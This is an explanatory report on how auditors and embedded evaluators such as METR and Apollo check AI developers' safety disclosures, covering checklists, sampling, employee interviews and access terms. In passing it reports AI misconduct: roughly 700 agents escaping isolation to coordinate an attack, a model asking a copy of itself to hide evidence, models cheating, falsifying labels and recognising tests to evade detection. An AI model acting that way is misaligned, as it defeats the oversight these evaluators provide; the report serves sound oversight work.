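The scores measured only how thoroughly each report described the work. A report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that decision. This is reasonable for a measure of reporting, but a weak test with a frank, detailed report can score higher than a strong test with a short one.

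### Why a high score does not show that a document is true

A scorer with only the document can see whether an entry is present, readable and relevant, but usually needs other evidence to check whether it is true. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scorecard rates Anthropic's summary without access to the training data. The Lab assumes that entries are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, and revises the score if someone later shows that an entry was wrong. Under this rule, the summary earned 100% for correctness in five of eight sections, but only 18% to 58% for completeness in those sections.

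The section on user data is short enough to work through. Anthropic answered "yes" when asked whether it had trained on people's interactions with the model, and "yes" again for its other services. It gave the type of data as text, and described in general terms when it trains on chats and coding sessions. The Lab's published weights account exactly for the section's transparency score of 45%:

| What the points were for | Available | Earned |
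|---|---|---|
| Filling in the two yes-or-no answers and the type of data | 11 | 11 |
| The accuracy of those three entries | 11 | 11 |
| Consistency with other sections and documents | 3 | 3 |
| Listing all the services involved, and nothing else | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

Anthropic therefore earned 11 of its 25 points for accuracy that the Lab assumed. Without the accuracy questions, it would have scored 14 out of 44, or 32%. There is no evidence that any of the three entries is false. But if Anthropic had also trained on images that users uploaded, its answer of "text" would still have earned the same points.

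A false answer could raise the score. A developer that answers "no" to both questions about user data can skip the rest of the section and score 100%, as the Swiss AI Initiative did for Apertus. The Lab could catch a false "no" only by noticing that it contradicts the developer's other documents. It would probably catch one from Anthropic, whose summary links to a public page about training on users' data, but a company that kept the practice out of all its documents could score 100%.

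Unknown omissions cause the same difficulty. The Lab's scheme gives 20 points for including every large public dataset the developer used. A scorer can see that a vague answer is incomplete, such as Anthropic's, which names Common Crawl and refers to "specialized datasets" on two other platforms. But if a developer used seven datasets and gave names, versions and links for only six, the entry would look complete.

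The other two schemes have the same weakness. Anthropic would have kept its point in the Stanford index even if it had left out one of its methods of acquiring data. An evaluator who spent one week on a test but reported four could still score well on an audit card. A low score is more informative than a high one, because anyone can confirm that a list of websites is missing, but a list that looks complete might still be wrong.

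Outsiders can sometimes find clues to what a developer may have left out. The Lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, which gives an investigator a specific website to ask about. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names GPTBot as the crawler and gives the collection period as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", but OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The earliest pages may have come from someone else's archive, but the entry does not explain the discrepancy. An auditor could settle the question by asking for the crawl records.

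## How can an auditor check that a developer's answers are complete and true?

An auditor who asks for crawl records or any other records still has to find out whether the developer handed over all of them. Financial auditors also get most of their information from the company they are checking, and they have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI auditors have.

### What financial auditors do with a company's word

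Towards the end of a financial audit, the company's managers sign a letter to the auditor confirming that they have provided all the relevant information and access they agreed to provide, and that the accounts include every transaction. Auditors call such statements written representations. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, if managers refuse to make these two statements, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. But a manager who has hidden a debt can also sign a letter denying that it exists, and under the same standard, written representations are not enough evidence by themselves for any of the matters they cover.

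The letter still has some value. Managers may check more carefully before signing it, and signing turns an omission into a false statement, as when a manager who has left out a debt signs that there are no others.

For stronger evidence, auditors test the records, and the direction of the test determines whether it checks truth or completeness. To check that recorded sales are real, an auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and looks for the delivery note behind each one. This cannot reveal a missing sale, because the auditor picks only from recorded sales. To test completeness, the auditor starts from a source that the ledger's keepers do not control, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, and looks for each delivery in the ledger. Auditors search for hidden debts in a similar way, by checking which payments made after the year ended were for debts the company already owed at year-end.

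An AI auditor could test whether an incident log is complete by finding incidents in customers' complaints, outside researchers' reports or raw alerts from monitoring software, then checking that each one is in the log. Suppose the auditor finds 59 incidents and all are in the log. If 5% of all incidents were missing from the log, the chance of this result would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that under 5% are missing. With 58 incidents the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion. If one of the 59 were missing, the auditor could be 95% confident only that under about 8% are missing. To show with the same confidence that under 1% are missing, the auditor would need 299 incidents, all of them in the log.

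This calculation is valid only if the 59 are a random sample of all incidents, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a company has had 1,000 incidents, half of them public. It logs every public one but only 60% of the others, so 200 are missing. An auditor who collects 59 incidents from news reports will find every one of them in the log and conclude that under 5% of all incidents are missing, when 20% are.

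A random sample is also unlikely to catch a single serious omission. If the company had 1,000 incidents and left out only the worst, a random sample of 59 of the 1,000 would have a 5.9% chance of including it. Financial auditors often check all the largest items and sample the rest for this reason. An AI auditor could likewise try to trace every severe incident it hears of.

Records that software keeps automatically may be the best starting point. A company's computing cluster usually keeps a record of each job, whichever team ran it. In the network example, the auditor could sample jobs from that record and check whether each hacking test among them appears in the developer's index. This might uncover the run in which another team got the model into the network, even if the safety team had left it out.

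### METR's assurance checklist

METR's assurance checklist is a close equivalent of the managers' letter. It lists assumptions METR wants to rely on, and the developer confirms or denies each one in writing. METR first used it when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Readers could not fully judge the questions because METR had redacted some details and the specific wording, as METR staff member Lucas Sato explained in an online comment.

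In October 2025, METR published the full list of ten assumptions it had sent to Anthropic for the sabotage review. The main ones are below, with what could go wrong if they were false.

| What Anthropic had to confirm or deny | The risk if it was false |
|---|---|
| No training had silently reduced a relevant dangerous ability | Tests would understate what the model could do |
| METR knew of any surprising feature that substantially affected such abilities, such as a notepad shared by many copies of the model | METR would be judging a weaker system than the real one |
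| The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it wrote | It could reason about deception without leaving a trace |
| There was no known reason to think the chain of thought misleadingly innocent, and training had not directly penalised it for mentioning deception or scheming | Innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of good intentions |
| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it | Low scores might be deliberate |
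| METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best seen inside the company | A failed test might only reflect METR's tools |
| METR had all other known information that researchers would consider essential for putting an upper limit on dangerous autonomous abilities | METR might be missing something it had not thought to ask about |

The last item is a catch-all in which METR asks the developer to fill in any gaps that METR had not thought of. Without it, a developer could mislead METR by answering every specific question truthfully while staying silent about a worse problem. The catch-all means that a developer with such a problem would have to disclose it, refuse to confirm the item, or make a false statement.

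However, the catch-all covers only what the developer knows, and that knowledge is scattered across teams. The person filling in the checklist could honestly confirm the catch-all without having heard of another team's result. Financial auditors face the same problem when managers sign "to the best of our knowledge and belief", and they are supposed to consider whether those managers are in a position to know. An AI auditor could ask the developer to name who answered each item and whom they consulted.

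A developer that had never looked for deliberate underperformance could truthfully report that it had not seen any. METR avoided this problem by also asking Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected such behaviour.

METR asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its own employees. Any employee who knew that an answer was wrong could then object, so giving a false answer would be riskier than if only a few executives saw the checklist.

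### How METR followed up on Anthropic's answers

The formal review began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft risk report, with the proposed redactions marked. Anthropic soon shared a draft of a parallel review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team as well. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, about what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Talking to Apollo gave METR information from someone other than the company, much as a financial auditor gets by writing directly to a client's bank.

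After reading the checklist answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail on five subjects.

METR asked Anthropic for evidence of how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors, which watch for bad behaviour by the models, and Anthropic supplied some. METR considered testing the monitors on its own examples of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples did not closely match what the monitors looked for. METR also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model and what Anthropic had done about it, and Anthropic supplied evidence on that too.

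METR took longer to get details of how much effective computing power had grown between models. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, and METR wanted it to check whether Opus 4 could be dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic first gave a little information about its method, and later explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms and said whether the model's final score on a coding test fitted the trend from early in training. METR still could not directly verify the estimates.

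METR's question about training pressure on the chain of thought led Anthropic to correct its checklist answer that this pressure was negligible. The correction mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might not need to write down a bad intention, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. This objection became one of the three significant issues in the final review.

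A request for more detail was enough to uncover the error. One correction from five follow-up requests is too little evidence to estimate how many other answers were wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat an answer as verified just because nobody has challenged it.

Finally, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or on anything the report depended on, such as the published documentation for Opus 4. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies did apply to the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks. This answer is narrower than the question, because an employee might have complained that the documentation was misleading without alleging a breach of the safety policy.

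METR also planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

A single interview is weak evidence. Suppose that for any false answer, one in five of the relevant employees would know the truth and tell METR. One interview would then have a 20% chance of exposing the false answer, and ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) if the interviewees' knowledge were independent. Employees who volunteer at their employer's request may also be unusually satisfied with the company or unusually worried about it.

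METR's two checks on the answers also interfere with each other. Publishing the answers inside the company lets more people notice mistakes, but leaves fewer people to interview whose accounts haven't been influenced by the answers. An auditor could avoid this by doing the interviews before the answers are published.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new, so Anthropic and METR had settled more than 11 of the original 23. Only 2 of the final 12 concerned missing or unclear information, and the rest concerned Anthropic's reasoning. The drop shows that the report improved during the review, but not how many problems METR missed. The process also depended on good faith, and a company determined to deceive METR could probably have passed the review.

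### What "adequate information" means

METR used a similar system to rate three of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and May 2026. For each major claim, it rated whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or had left ambiguities that it could easily have resolved by sharing more ("adequacy of information"). It rated the reasoning separately ("analytical rigor").

| Review | Claims | Information sufficient | Significant issue with information | Information not rated | Significant issue with reasoning |
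|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| May 2026, automated research (updated version) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The March and May figures describe Anthropic's reports after revision. Anthropic changed its sabotage report in response to METR's questions and the first draft of METR's review. These changes removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. METR published reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original. This is sensible because the original is better evidence of what Anthropic disclosed without prompting.

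In the March review, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It initially had a significant issue with the information on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for such tasks, and it then gave METR more details of the results. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

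A developer's voluntary correction can reduce an evaluator's worry about a model while also reducing its trust in the developer's other results. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that this slightly reduced its worry about the model but also slightly raised its expectation that other experiments in Anthropic's report had errors nobody had caught.

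METR could also compare Anthropic's claims with other evidence. Anthropic believed that training meant to give the model a good character had been largely effective. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not tested the two models in exactly the same way. This and similar evidence made METR doubt that Anthropic's assessment had caught every kind of misbehaviour.

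### A survey of 16 employees

The May 2026 review is the clearest warning against reading too much into a rating of "sufficient". Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating scientific research. Most of its earlier tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so its argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

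Five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five directly and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In March, METR criticised the phrase "0 of 16" as somewhat overstated, but accepted that all five had changed their answers. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue with the information in the original report, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

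METR therefore repeated the error in one review and learned of it only in the next. It asked many questions the first time but relied on a summary of the five conversations, and in May it still had only summaries. An auditor could have caught the mistake by comparing the reported total with the 16 original responses and the follow-up messages.

Anthropic was expected to correct the count, so METR dropped the issue from its updated review and rated the information sufficient. METR still found that the survey provided little evidence, for several reasons. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic had also told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached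 a higher risk level, and had labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have put pressure on them, though METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

METR also doubted that people can judge such things well. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

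The argument also had a flaw that better survey data would not have fixed. Anthropic treated the risk as low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's original evidence alone.

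METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Non-public details from Anthropic helped but were not enough alone. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more. A reader who saw only that METR had rated the information sufficient and agreed with the conclusion could easily think that Anthropic had proved its case.

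Auditors will not always have outside evidence of this kind. Months of public use can reveal what a released model does, but not what a company's unreleased models do on its own computers.

### One questionnaire for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, its early-2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered unreleased models. METR got access to the models and their raw chains of thought, and used a questionnaire to collect non-public information on what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report.

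METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. The private reports let each company correct METR's understanding before anything became public. Asking several companies similar questions may also help an evaluator judge their answers. If three companies describe a type of incident and the fourth reports none, the evaluator has reason to ask the fourth for more detail.

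Companies could leave the pilot silently, which may have persuaded them to join, but it also gave them leverage, because an evaluator who keeps pressing for an awkward document risks losing the company's whole contribution. By contrast, in the March and May reviews of Anthropic, METR had permission throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a review was never published.

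METR was unusually open about how its need for good working relationships shaped the pilot. In addition to the silent exit and a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It still stood by its conclusions.

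Leaving out a claim that is both weak and irrelevant is ordinary good editing. But METR made these judgements while wanting the companies to cooperate again, and readers cannot tell whether it would have decided borderline cases differently without that incentive. A rule written in advance about which findings to include would reduce the problem, as would consequences for companies that stop cooperating.

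The questionnaire remained useful after the pilot. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the key questions when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who keeps earlier answers can look for changes and ask what caused them. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since that suggested it would notice worse behaviour too. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a shorter incident log could mean that fewer incidents occurred, that the company detected a smaller share of them, or that it reported fewer of those it detected. Comparing the log with the company's other records can reveal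 only the last of these. METR said evaluators need deep access to internal systems to test detection, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

### Can employees fill the gaps?

Employees can tell an auditor about results that were never written down. They can also correct a company's written answers if they know what the company said and feel safe disagreeing. Homewood and colleagues recommended private interviews for this reason. But privacy can be hard to achieve. If only three people worked on a model's monitoring system, their manager may easily guess which of them described its faults. An auditor can make guessing harder by choosing the interviewees itself, speaking to many people, and asking all of them the same questions.

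Whistleblower protection covers employees who report a problem that no auditor has asked about. It has to protect them from dismissal and from contracts that forbid them to speak. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi discussed a 2024 letter that called for giving employees a way to act if AI companies were endangering safety, and a controversy over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of the company. If employees are afraid to complain, a company can truthfully tell an auditor that it has received no complaints.

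Whistleblowing and ordinary consultation can be hard to distinguish from leaking. NDTV reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company dismissed him in 2024 for sharing a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers. He saw this as asking for feedback, but said OpenAI saw it as leaking sensitive information.

### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A larger dispute began in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it. The first reports, on October 1, were that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential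 company information*).

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It described a significant breach of trust and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not publicly described what the three did.

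Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied knowingly going beyond their roles in their dealings with outsiders. They said that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

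The other two cases were not mainly about METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

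Later reporting favours OpenAI's side in one respect. OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported this on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

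The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the rules were still taking shape. OpenAI has not published the written policies in force that summer, the terms of its agreement with METR or the messages, all of which would help to resolve this. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers followed the team's normal practice and that practice broke a written rule.

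OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling how its secrets leave the company, even to an evaluator who has promised to keep them. Disappearing messages are bad for an audit as well as for security, because they leave no record of what the company disclosed. But the researchers' main concern is also reasonable. They warn that colleagues who do not know what is allowed will become afraid to work closely with outside safety groups. An auditor may then get slower and more guarded answers, and be unable to tell whether employees have shared everything they know or are afraid to say more.

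The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. For an audit, such rules could name the subjects employees may discuss without further approval, and provide a channel that keeps a record but does not let managers read private interviews. They could also protect employees who use that channel in good faith, even if they disclose too much by mistake. An auditor could ask the company to say promptly if it dismisses or reassigns the auditor's main contact, and could then interview that person before relying on a replacement's answers.

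## What access do outside evaluators get when they work inside a company?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company, usually in its offices and on its computers, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have long worked on site. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since let evaluators in, but on very different terms.

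### The case for working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally long before releasing them, so a model with bad aims could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training before outsiders test the final checkpoint.

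Many risks also depend on how the company controls the model. Suppose two companies run identical models, but one monitors all of its AI agents and the other monitors half of them. A test of the model would give the same result for both, although the second company is much more likely to miss a misbehaving agent.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see its chain of thought on only two of those days. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But models are increasingly able to recognise tests, and Astra remarked in 41–51% of samples that it might be in one. Because of these remarks and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

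The model's written remarks alone would not justify so much doubt. Suppose it suspected a test only when it wrote that it did, and that the 41–51% figure applies to the runs with data labels. Then it suspected nothing in at least 49% of those runs. Even if all the falsified labels came from these, the falsification rate among them would still be very low, at under 0.4%. The result is uninformative only if the model often recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo could hardly rule that out in three days, and a model may write its reasoning for an audience. When Apollo asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

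An embedded evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reading transcripts of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives several other reasons for working on site. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify its accuracy, and the originals change constantly. Evaluators on site can compare what the company tells them with what they see, and ask for more when the two don't match. Those already there when an incident happens can start investigating without first negotiating a contract.

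### Dependence, capacity and scope

Embedding also makes evaluators more dependent on the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

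Despite these ties, METR publicly criticised Anthropic in both of its November 2026 reports, although readers cannot tell whether it softened or dropped other criticisms. The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company allows it.

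A voluntary system is also unfair to companies that take part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that they risk embarrassment and legal trouble, which a company can avoid by letting nobody in. This could persuade developers to stay out or offer only shallow access.

Few organisations are qualified to evaluate AI developers from the inside. METR took part in the Hugging Face investigation and now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says evaluators may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing to do embedded work. If so, embedding would partly replace other checks, at least until evaluators could hire more people.

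Anthropic is trying to increase the supply. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This could relieve the shortage, but half of the money would come from a company that needs evaluating. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Some operational dependence is unavoidable, however, when evaluators work in the company's offices on its computers.

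Access is of little use to evaluators who lack the skill to use it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research supports embedding evaluators in companies, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Evaluators who work in a company's building may still be allowed to examine only a small part of what the company does.

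### Six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in

A three-person outside team worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The members were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR published the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

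The team was able to describe how the agents had worked together. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 700 agents isolated, but they found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. An outsider testing the finished model through an ordinary interface could not have discovered this, because the discovery depended on messages that hundreds of agents had sent one another inside OpenAI's systems.

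Being on site also helped when the evidence was unclear. The investigators asked OpenAI how it had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the information they first received had limitations.

Even so, the team had very little time. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, or about 12 minutes for each of the 700 agents. The team therefore had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This approach was probably good enough to find patterns that appeared in many transcripts, but the team could easily have missed something important that appeared in only one.

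The investigators also could not query the model involved. They could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but could not change the instructions and rerun the model to see whether it would still attack. Without experiments like this, it is hard to tell whether the model attacked because of its training, the wording of the task or the influence of other agents.

The team also lacked direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so it could not independently check that the transcripts were complete and had to rely mainly on OpenAI's selection. Its findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents in the transcripts did, but much weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

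METR had much less time and access than it had proposed in July for such investigations. It reported these limits openly and called the investigation "brief" in its title.

### METR's team at Anthropic

The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, is closer to what the two chief executives promised. Anthropic provides computers and office space for a six-person METR team. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

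"Employee-like" access is vague, because an accountant and a research director at the same company see very different things. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines it as access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Anthropic's risk team is a sensible benchmark because METR is partly checking that team's work. But if Anthropic withholds something from its own risk team, METR may not see it either.

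Amodei described the access as "ongoing", so METR does not have to finish within a set number of weeks. He wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, and speak directly to employees.

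*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions but can require some redactions, which METR may disclose.

### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover how the parties set and revise the scope, how they resolve disputes, how assessors deal with employees, and when assessors can publish. They also require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already stated some of its expectations in September, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

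**Apollo Research** has the longest pilot with a published end point. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. The team will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion
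- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training changes, and information from its monitoring systems. It also promised computing power, tools, and researchers who could explain the material. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms from OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims.

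METR will begin with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, transcripts from training and testing, and records of misbehaviour that the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access.

A developer that picks one training run for scrutiny could pick the one in which the model behaved best. Choosing the largest run makes this difficult, because a run's size has nothing to do with how well the model behaved. But METR's findings may not apply to smaller runs with different tasks and rewards.

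**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also review selected tests, many past transcripts and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and run some of their own tests. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

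OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends there. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

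More seriously, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board committee will receive the full report. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that internal models create risks long before release, so the public will not learn what Transluce finds about the models for which its access matters most.

**Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Unlike the others, it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That may be useful for safety but provides less independent scrutiny than an assessment written for the public.

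### Evidence from conversations

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish independently that the information is true or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it has independent proof. If the logs are missing, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, but it cannot present the engineer's statement as a finding.

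Asking for corroboration is reasonable because employees can misremember or know only part of a story. OpenAI also has a legal reason for caution, since courts can order companies to hand over what outside investigators write. For example, a US federal court made Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A company would not want one engineer's mistaken remark to appear in such a report as fact.

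But an auditor normally decides for itself when it has enough evidence. Under this rule, if no record exists, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish an OpenAI employee's account. Even if three engineers independently described the same gap, Apollo would still need OpenAI's attestation unless their agreement counted as independent proof. Interviews help most with things that nobody wrote down, and the rule makes those things the hardest to report.

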